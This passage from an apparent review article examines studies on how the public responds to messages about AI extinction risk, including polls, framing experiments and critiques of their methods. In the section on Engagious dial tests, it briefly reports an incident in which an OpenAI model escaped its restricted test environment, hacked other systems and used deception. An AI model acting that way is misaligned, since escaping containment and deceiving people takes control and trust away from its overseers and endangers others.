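| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The less people had heard before, the more their estimates rose (a correlation of −0.38). All the groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers did not move further just because they began lower. People who knew the arguments well had presumably already taken them into account, so hearing them again gave them little reason to change their minds. Estimates fell among experts, but that result comes from only two people.

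The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which overstates the evidence because it compares "no effect" with whichever hypothesis fits the data best. A Bayes factor that treats every possible split as equally likely beforehand is about 590, which is still very strong evidence.

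The study's design is a bigger problem than its statistics. There was no control group, and the audience had just spent an hour with a speaker whose view was obvious from the book's title. The survey was anonymous, which reduces but does not remove the pressure to be polite. Newcomers may have felt that pressure more, since they had no settled opinion to defend. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who left early or lost interest may have been the least convinced. Because the familiarity question came last, people who had just changed their minds might have decided in retrospect that they had known only a little.

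The audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll with the same wording. Only one of the 89 had heard nothing about the arguments, and nearly half knew a great deal or called themselves experts. The 15 newcomers were interested enough to spend an evening on the subject. Newcomers in the general public might change their views more, because the argument is new to them, or less, because they would not have chosen to attend. They would be unlikely to listen for an hour, and most would encounter the argument in a news story or short article.

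## Arguments and news coverage about extinction

Most people who hear that AI could cause human extinction hear it in a news headline or short article. Some critics object to this coverage because they think it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, fake images and job losses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) lists the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell and the Meta executive Nick Clegg among those who have made this argument. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by several AI researchers, argues that the coverage could have this effect because people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about what matters. For example, a parliament that debates rogue superintelligence has less time to debate facial recognition.

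Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long. Critics who raise the distraction objection assume instead that such messages work, but at the expense of other issues.

### Three experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people from Prolific, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Study 1 (February 2024) had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 (May) had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 (June) had 4,800 Americans.

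Some participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, all about existential risks, all about immediate risks or all about benefits. Others saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

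In Study 3, which asked all three questions, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and thought the immediate harms more likely. Bias, misinformation and job losses remained among their main worries even if they had just read about catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising because existential harms threaten all of humanity. People who consider an event nearly impossible may not try hard to imagine its consequences.

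The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings compared with no headlines. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses, about three of which would look significant by chance even if headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. Only the figures marked † are significant after that adjustment.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
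|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28† | not reported | +0.25† |
| The same, on a longer scale (1–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18† | not reported | +0.12 |
| The same, on a longer scale (1–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
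| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms would be negative. Only one figure is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = .051). Study 3 did not reproduce this fall, and judging from the published p-value, its results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. Study 2 was the only one with British participants, and each person in it rated just one statement of each kind, but it is unclear whether either explains the difference.

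As in Study 1, reading about extinction may have made people slightly more worried about present harms, perhaps because an alarming headline reminds them of other things they dislike about AI.

Demand effects could explain some of the rise in existential concern, because the control group read nothing. They are less of a problem for the test of distraction, since few participants would guess that the researchers expected them to care less about bias. The question about capability is also vague. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, so someone who had learned that AI could cause a catastrophe might give a higher rating without expecting one.

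### Public attention over several years

The three experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make individual readers noticeably less concerned about immediate harms. The distraction objection is broader, though. Participants could give both bias and extinction the highest rating, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. Critics also worry about distracting journalists, politicians and funders, who did not take part. The experiments also began almost a year after extinction became a major news story, so the control group had already seen plenty of similar headlines.

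Research on agenda-setting, the influence of news on which issues people consider important, is closer to the critics' concern. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites a Swedish study in which issues that received more coverage in traditional news media became more important to the public over time. If coverage of extinction displaced coverage of present harms, people might gradually care less about those harms, even though no single headline had that effect.

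There is little sign in the coverage itself that extinction has displaced near-term risks. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 opinion articles about AI published in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, and sorted them by whether the main argument concerned a concrete near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk. From 2022 onwards, the articles put more emphasis on near-term risks, although extinction was in the international news for much of 2023. The sample is small, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

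Larger studies also found that extinction takes up a modest share of the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined coverage in 27 countries and found that existential risks came fifth out of six categories, well behind societal and legal risks. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected about 31,000 articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and found that socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common kind. American outlets on the right wrote most about misuse by malicious people, and those on the left about socioeconomic and environmental risks. AI coverage as a whole did become more alarming after the release of ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent,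 but that language could refer to any danger, including job losses.

Both sides can cite examples from policy. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, half a year after extinction became front-page news, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Nobody can observe what the order or the summit would have covered if extinction had not been in the news.

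Public awareness has also grown since these studies. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many Americans on Prolific named AI when asked for three likely causes of human extinction. The share was 7 percent in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in 2026. The latest survey had about 300 participants and a margin of error of roughly five points, and the Observatory warns that some people did not take the questions seriously. The Observatory suggests that faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI caused the recent rise. News coverage may have led many more people to think about extinction, but the survey did not measure whether they now think less about anything else.

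### Articles about benefits and risks

Hou and colleagues chose alarming texts for their catastrophe group partly because an earlier experiment had suggested that such framing changes opinions. That experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, tested about 3,000 Americans in May 2024, using a panel matched to the census. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of just over 400 words on AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. Others read an article of similar length on the risks in the same areas, for example that students might no longer learn to write.

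The table shows the differences from a control group that read only the definition. All answers were on seven-point scales.

| Opinion | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a good effect on the five areas | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for federal regulation | no significant change | +0.21 |
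| Science solves problems rather than creating new ones | no significant change | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | no significant change | +0.31 |

The published text gives the same figures for the second and third rows, which may be a copying error. If both are correct, the two articles moved support for developing AI 0.91 points apart, or 15 percent of the length of the scale. The two sentences in Bingaman's experiment moved it 0.18 points apart on a shorter scale, or less than 5 percent of its length. The researchers attribute the larger effect to the articles being longer and giving several reasons each. Because the reasons were presented together, it is impossible to tell which one persuaded people.

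On every measure, the risks article had at least about twice the effect of the benefits article. Bad news may be more persuasive, but part of the gap could come from how the researchers selected participants. They removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to skip, so impatient people remained only in that group. If impatient people are less favourable to AI, for example, the benefits article would look more effective than it was and the risks article less effective. Comparing the two article groups directly is safer because both faced the same rule.

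The effect on support for regulation was much smaller than the effect on support for AI. Many people may have already wanted regulation, whatever they thought of the technology. The benefits article did not reduce support for regulation, although the researchers had expected it to. In another preregistered experiment, with 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's effect on the environment did reduce it (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). Perhaps good news weakens the case for a rule only when it concerns the problem the rule is meant to solve.

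Neither experiment tested a warning about extinction. The risks article was mostly about harms that readers could imagine in a school or a hospital, so an article about superintelligence may not have the same effect.

### Reactions to single arguments

Katja Grace and Nathan Young's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (AI Impacts, 2024) describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments about extinction, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

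In the main poll, 65 percent of participants did not change their estimate, 20 percent raised it and 15 percent lowered it. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points. The slight excess of increases over decreases (100 to 75) could be due to chance (p ≈ .06).

In the first poll, which listed counterarguments with each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. The imbalance between decreases and increases is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ .01). Many of those who lowered their estimate said they had found the argument fairly compelling. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates rose slightly overall. They believe the counterarguments caused the decreases, which is plausible, but the polls were small and people were not randomly assigned to them.

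A counterargument may have more influence than its quality deserves if readers side with whichever argument they see last. One commenter on the post suggested testing this by following each counterargument with a reply. If the estimates then rose again, people would be responding to whichever argument came last. News articles that end by quoting a sceptic may have a similar effect.

The three arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control. One was "human non-alignment". As *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* explains it, people who get along well enough today might choose very different futures if AI gave them much more power, and some of those futures would be catastrophic by other people's standards. The other two were about catastrophic tools and the speed of change. Arguments that describe AI as a second species or a competent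 agent with bad goals, which are closer to the usual case about superintelligence, did less well. This order resembles the polls in which Americans worried more about what people do with AI than about what AI might do by itself.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners use it constantly. This may be because the text said that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", while participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24 percent and a median of 11 percent. Someone who answered 20 percent and then reads that experts say 5 percent has a good reason to lower their estimate. If so, the argument did persuade people, because they moved towards the experts' view.

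The ranking is uncertain because only about 45 people read each argument. The results for the control argument also cast doubt on it. The control argument was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, yet it raised estimates more than at least two serious arguments did, ranking third worst. It was also rated third most compelling. Grace and Young take this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a relevant argument from an irrelevant one. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that people may have meant it was a convincing argument about music, because nobody had asked them how well it supported a claim about extinction. Asking whether an argument is compelling is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether beliefs changed.

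### Sliders, buttons and typed numbers

Participants in the AI Impacts polls gave their probabilities by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range. Those who used buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates than the others. Young suggests that the buttons for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent" made low answers seem more acceptable. People typing into a blank box may not think of entering a number as low as half a percent.

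Sliders produced many more changes in both directions than buttons did. It is hard to put a slider back in the same place, so a person who still believes 20 percent might land on 17 or 24. Much of the apparent change in belief was probably due to this imprecision. Buttons miss changes within a range, because a person who goes from 6 to 24 percent would still choose the button for 5 to 25.

Researchers also have to convert button answers, which are ranges, into numbers before averaging them. Grace and Young used something like the geometric mean of each range. For 5 to 25 percent, the geometric mean is √(5 × 25), or about 11 percent, while the midpoint is 15 percent. Neither method is wrong, but the choice can change an average by several percentage points.

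The figure in a headline such as "the public sees a 15 percent chance of extinction" therefore depends on both what people believe and how the survey had them answer. Results from sliders and buttons are not comparable, so a difference between two surveys with different formats does not show a trend. The lowest option at the Harvard event was "under 5 percent", which gave people who thought extinction very unlikely fewer low options than the AI Impacts buttons did. Changes within one survey are easier to interpret if the format stays the same and the researchers report how many people moved in each direction.

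The wording of the event also matters. Another commenter could not tell whether "substantially disempowered" meant a fate as bad as extinction or a fairly comfortable life in which machines run most things. People who read it the second way could give a high probability without being very worried.

### Before-and-after tests of articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about these dangers, has tested how people respond to real news items. Its paper *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants named three possible causes of human extinction and estimated the probability that AI would cause it within a century. They then read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI, and answered again.

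The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Depending on the item, 26 to 64 percent of participants (40 percent on average) also ranked AI higher among the causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time. Videos had a larger effect than articles. Support for military involvement in AI did not rise.

The share of people with "raised awareness" is the weaker of the two results because the Observatory counted increases but grouped decreases with no change. By that rule, the main AI Impacts poll would have raised the awareness of 20 percent of its participants, and the 15 percent who moved the other way would be grouped with those who did not move. The average estimate avoids this problem because decreases lower it.

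In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven new items. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Of the participants who read an article in *The Economist*, 52 percent ranked AI higher or newly mentioned it, compared with around 30 percent for two items from Fox News. More than 80 percent of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time* at least somewhat, while 55 to 62 percent trusted Fox. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive.

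Trust is a reasonable explanation, but the items differed in much more than their outlets. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI. Even within *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's demand to shut down AI development raised the average estimate by 11 points, while a piece by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI raised it by about 4. The outlet cannot account for that gap. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show everyone the same article under different outlets' logos.

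### Why these gains are probably too large

None of the Observatory's surveys had a control group. The rise of 6.8 points in the first test combines several things:

observed rise = effect of the message + effect of answering twice + demand effects

Suppose a control group had watched a video about AI in medicine, and its estimate had risen from 13.5 to 16 percent. The message about extinction would then account for 4.3 points (6.8 − 2.5) of the 6.8-point rise. Nobody knows the real figure for a control group, but demand effects probably push estimates up after a warning, so the 6.8-point rise is more likely to overstate the message's effect than to understate it.

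Another problem with the open question is that people who have just watched a video about AI will have AI in mind when they list three causes of extinction. Some of the 40 percent may have remembered the video without changing their opinion. Asking again a month later would help distinguish recall from a change of opinion. The Observatory did not do this, although it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

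Many randomised experiments also compare two messages that share most of their content. Any effect common to both cancels out, whereas a before-and-after test measures the effect of the whole message. The vivid stories about AI risks, for example, all raised concern, but the two versions differed very little in how much they raised it.

How researchers calculate Cohen's d can widen the gap further. Some divide the average change by the spread of the changes instead of the spread of the answers. Most people give similar answers both times, so the changes vary less than the answers do. If the two sets of answers have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, the spread of the changes is √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.63, times the spread of the answers. The same average change then gives a d about 1.6 times as large.

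In Hou and colleagues' experiment, a before-and-after comparison alone would have understated the effect of the catastrophe articles, because the other groups became slightly more positive about AI. The risks article in *Science Communication* also had a sizeable effect in a randomised experiment.

### A three-minute explanation of superintelligence

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson describes a pilot study that included an explanation of superintelligence. Wilson recruited 80 Americans through Prolific and 20 friends and relatives, and randomly gave each person one of four texts. The text on superintelligence took about three minutes, including the questions, and adapted an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In Wilson's version, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. A "Saint" would look after the child's interests, a "Sycophant"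 would seek the child's approval, and a "Schemer" would pursue a hidden plan. All three could pass any test the child could devise. People who train a system more intelligent than themselves would be in the child's position.

Of the 25 people who read this text, 80 percent said it had made them at least slightly more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 52 percent who said moderately or much more concerned. One person became less concerned. Across all four texts, 79 percent of readers reported more concern and 81 percent reported more support for federal regulation.

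These percentages are much higher than in any of the other studies, and the questions probably explain most of the difference. Wilson asked people whether the reading had affected their concern, without measuring it beforehand. To answer, they had to remember how they felt a few minutes earlier, and the question implied that something should have changed. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of increase, one was no change and one was a decrease, so people who answered at random would have reported more concern 60 percent of the time.

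In Wilson's pilot, a story about humans gradually losing control had the highest average score, 1.88 on a scale from −1 to 3, compared with 1.36 for the superintelligence analogy. The differences between the four texts were not statistically significant (p = .18), so the pilot cannot establish that the analogy works better or worse than the others. Wilson concludes that it is "highly tractable" to influence concern about AI, citing a Cohen's f of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had a moderate effect. However, Cohen's f measures how far the averages for the four texts differ from each other, not how much the texts changed people's concern. It would be zero if all four had raised concern by the same large amount, and also if none had any effect.

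The text about expert opinion scored 1.52, slightly above the analogy, although it too mentioned a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe. In the AI Impacts poll, the expert argument came last. Wilson's readers had not given a number to compare with the experts' 5 percent, so they could treat it as alarming news. The same figure may therefore raise concern among people who had never thought about the odds but lower the estimates of people who had just guessed a higher number.

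## What the findings mean for outreach

People who write or speak to the public about superintelligence may want their audience to worry more, understand the problem, support a law, or take action, such as writing to a representative. Audiences often skip one of these stages or stop partway, so one does not reliably lead to the next.

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 25 percent of voters expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2 percent who did both, so voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than voters in general to name AI as a top issue (roughly 7 percent compared with 6 percent).

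People can also support a policy without sharing the fear behind it. In the 2023 AIMS survey, respondents on average leaned slightly toward disagreeing that AI is likely to cause human extinction (3.86 on a seven-point scale), but leaned toward supporting a ban on AI that is smarter than humans (4.66). By June 2026, voters preferred required safety reviews of the most capable models to voluntary ones by nearly three to one, according to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). A campaign for a law requiring these reviews may have less need to win new supporters than to make existing ones care enough to act.

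### Perceived risk, trust and policy support

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the answers of the same 1,099 Americans to find out who wants to restrict AI. They measured support for slowing AI development through public campaigns or regulation, and for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. They measured perceived risk by averaging responses to four statements, one about extinction and three about harm to the respondent, to people in the United States and to future generations.

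The table shows a correlation and a coefficient for each factor. The correlation measures how closely the factor alone is related to support. The coefficient measures that relationship among people who are alike on the other three factors and on characteristics such as age, income and politics. A coefficient of 0.49 means that, among such people, those one standard deviation higher on the factor were on average 0.49 standard deviations higher in support.

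| | Slowing AI: correlation | Slowing AI: coefficient | Bans: correlation | Bans: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was the best predictor of support for both kinds of restriction. Suppose a message raises perceived risk by 0.3 standard deviations, a good result for a short text. If the link were entirely causal, support for slowing AI would rise by 0.3 × 0.49, or about 0.15 standard deviations. That is less than a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale.

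The true effect is probably smaller. Some people may see AI as risky because they already dislike the industry and want to restrict it. Others tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which would raise their scores for both perceived risk and support for bans. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey can't establish causes.

People who trusted the government more were also more supportive of regulation, but only after adjusting for the other factors. Without that adjustment, trust in government was almost unrelated to support. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI systems, and both kinds of trust are associated with less support for restrictions. A campaign that raised trust in all institutions could therefore make regulation less popular.

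Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the measure partly captured perceived efficacy. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the coefficients fell to 0.08. Belief that regulation can work may therefore matter more than trust in the people doing it. This would fit Roniger's experiment, in which that belief was associated with more support for a regulator.

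### Jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues are mainly interested in getting people to act. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risks, and their co-authors come from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. All four take the risk of extinction seriously, but they advise campaigners to talk about other subjects.

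In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. This method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

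If a message is shown 100 times and people choose it as the most compelling 40 times and the least compelling 15 times, its score is (40 − 15) / 100 = 0.25. A score of zero means that people chose it as the most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People more often rejected the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

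Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI. Roniger's readers did not avoid the subject after reading about catastrophe.

The theme ranking does not fit the third explanation well. Inequality and mental health are familiar problems, but messages about them did worse than messages about weapons of mass destruction. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. With three messages per theme, a theme's rank depends partly on how well the researchers wrote each message.

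The scores are also relative, so they show that jobs ranked first among the six themes but not whether any theme would move people to act. They come from participants' own judgments of what would make them act, not from counts of signatures. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, because they felt it was up to them to retrain. This is a serious problem for a campaign that plans to mobilise people through worries about work.

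### Two groups that might act

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend two audiences, drawn from a separate survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between pairs of opposing statements, and software sorted people with similar answers into 20 groups.

The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people, mostly have mid-level office jobs. They use AI a great deal and worry about what it will do to their jobs. They protest and take part in other civic action much more often than average. The "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million, are slightly older, more affluent and socially progressive. They vote and sign petitions, and they worry more about society than about their own jobs. Sixty percent of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

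The researchers selected these groups largely because their members were already concerned and politically active. They may well be easier to mobilise, but the study does not show that messages about jobs or children affect them more than they affect other people. The World Guardians also worry about AI in warfare and politics, so a message about catastrophe might suit them better than it suits the general public.

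### High concern in 2026

In a paper published in November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing. The share of Americans who name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction has since risen, and Brookings says US opinion of AI has turned "starkly negative" over the past year.

This makes part of the paper out of date but does not refute its main premise, which is about salience, the priority people give an issue compared with others. The paper was written with the knowledge that most people express worry when asked. Jain's figure of 6 percent suggests that salience was still low in mid-2026, when concern was already high.

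Recent events fit the paper's advice less well. The paper predicted that everyday harms would bring AI to public attention, but the Existential Risk Observatory attributes the recent rise in awareness partly to news about rogue AI, which is much closer to loss of control. These incidents also give the public a precedent, which Trippenbach and colleagues thought was missing. Messages about extinction might score better now, but no one appears to have repeated the test.

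A smaller study from summer 2026 suggests that a real incident can help. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they reacted to each part of a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its claims about catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

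For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says talk of future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering. Participants mentioned *Terminator* and *2001*, but the comparison apparently didn't lead them to dismiss the danger.

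However, the second script differed from the first in more than the incident. It also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious gives no figures for the difference between the rounds. It recommends starting with present harms, then describing the incident, and finally turning to catastrophe, but it does not report comparing this order with any other.

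In the first round, participants supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more open to specific measures, such as an emergency off switch, than to "more regulation" in general. A campaign that only aims to pass such measures may not need to persuade people that extinction is likely.

### The case for speaking plainly

Nate Soares argues for the opposite approach in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). He thinks people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so openly and often, because listeners notice when a speaker seems embarrassed by a belief and take it less seriously. Speakers can also point out that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the concern.

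Soares also argues that a mild proposal can make a grave warning less believable. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. One of its authors thought a slightly weaker version might have survived. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a new industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations.

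Soares's main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The authors approached seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Many other well-known people endorsed it. But emails to celebrities the authors did not know got few replies, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. This suggests that some influential people will take a blunt warning seriously, but it is little evidence of how the general public would respond.

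The tests of blunt messages on ordinary readers and listeners are not much stronger. In Wilson's pilot, 56 percent of those who read the explanation of superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation, but the questions encouraged such answers. At Soares's Harvard event, agreement that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority started at 93 percent, which left little room for it to rise, and ended at 96 percent. Kestin and Soares did find that newcomers raised their estimates of the risk, but they had no control group.

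None of this directly contradicts Trippenbach and colleagues, since a message can be the least popular of six with the public and still persuade a senator over dinner. But the results do count against the idea that frankness is always the best way to mobilise a mass audience. The Engagious test also casts doubt on Soares's tactic of citing company heads' warnings, at least with conservatives, who were not persuaded by them. Scientists with no product to sell might be more convincing.

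### Explaining what AI is

The FrameWorks Institute instead aimed to help people see how AI can reproduce social inequality and why it needs regulation. For *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 Americans for two hours each, mainly about the use of AI in policing, child welfare and health care.

Researchers found five obstacles to public understanding of AI. People used "AI" for any impressive new device and did not know how predictive algorithms work. They focused on whether AI would replace humans, attributed its errors to glitches rather than biased data, and blamed its harms on bad actors. They thought of Alexa and Fitbit more readily than of robots taking over the world.

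Interviewees also switched between two ideas of intelligence. They considered AI superior to humans when they thought of intelligence as storing information, but considered humans irreplaceable when they thought of it as sentience, including creativity and emotion, because a machine could not care about a child or a patient.

The belief that AI is sentient appeared in a later pilot survey for the 2026 report, in which FrameWorks Institute asked 250 people on Prolific to define AI in their own words. FrameWorks found four themes in the answers: AI as an imitation of human intelligence, as a human creation, as computation, and as a "sentient, autonomous entity". It does not say how common each theme was.

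Each participant then read one of five definitions, and two worked best. One defined AI as "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data". The other described AI as able to process data and find patterns but lacking human awareness or consciousness. Both reduced participants' focus on AI as sentient, although FrameWorks does not report by how much. Across all five definitions, 21 percent of participants, or about 53 people, said their understanding had changed. The study compared responses before and after reading, without a control group.

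Three larger experiments between July 2022 and March 2023 tested 32 messages on 7,867 adults and included control groups, which read nothing. Compared with the control group, two messages about the people who design, test and use AI reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans, one by about 4 percent and the other by about 6 percent. A message that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent.

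These effects are modest, and some may be due to chance. With 32 messages and at least five sets of questions, about eight comparisons would look significant even if no message had any effect. The first experiment also tested two pattern-finding definitions, one of which said that AI lacks consciousness, and asked participants whether AI can develop consciousness. But the results FrameWorks published to support its advice do not include that comparison, so the evidence that the definitions reduce belief in sentient AI comes mainly from the pilot, focus groups and interviews.

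Hearing that AI isn't conscious reassured people in the focus groups and interviews who had said it could one day take over. FrameWorks Institute considers this a success, because it pushes "existential fears" into the background and lets people concentrate on what they can control. Someone worried about superintelligence could call it a failure, because participants felt safer for a reason that doesn't bear on their safety. The usual argument for extinction risk does not require AI to be conscious.

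The FrameWorks Institute's later toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), has a similar problem. It advises communicators not to portray AI as unstoppable or as having its own intentions, and recommends defining AI as pattern-finding partly because this "counters myths about consciousness or autonomy". But the toolkit came out in August 2026, the same month Engagious told its focus groups about a model that had broken out of its test environment. AI systems can now carry out long tasks with little human direction, so a definition that leads people to think autonomy is a myth will mislead them. A better explanation would keep FrameWorks' point that people build and deploy these systems, and add that the builders do not always control what the systems do.

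### Letters from the future

A climate experiment shows that a message can move people emotionally without changing anything else. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American parents to read about two possible versions of 2050 in a factual report, a letter from a stranger living in that year, or a letter from their own future child. AI wrote the letters, and parents in the last group supplied their child's name and chose a picture. The analysis covered the 1,654 parents who read about both futures.

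| Difference from the factual report | Letter from a stranger | Letter from own child |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy with people in 2050 | +0.63 points | +0.54 points |
| Support for climate policies (1–7) | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Share who donated a $0.50 bonus | +3 percentage points (not significant) | +4 percentage points (not significant) |
| Perceived likelihood of the good future (1–7) | −0.42 points | −0.30 points |

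Parents who felt more empathy also supported climate policies more, by 0.52 points for each point of empathy. The stranger's letter raised empathy by 0.63 points, so if empathy caused this difference in support, the letter should have raised support by about 0.33 points. It did not raise support at all, and the data make an increase of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Either empathy does not cause much support, or the letters also lowered support in some other way. They may have done so by making the good future seem less likely, although the researchers found this effect in an analysis they had not planned.

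More parents dropped out of the analysis in the letter groups, apparently because they had not read about both futures. The remaining letter readers may have been unusually interested, which would probably make the letters look more effective than they were. The result for donations is less certain because an increase of 9 or 10 percentage points is still possible. The letters also did not make people more afraid, hopeful or motivated, so the experiment is a warning about empathy in particular. People may also have firmer opinions on climate policy than on superintelligence.

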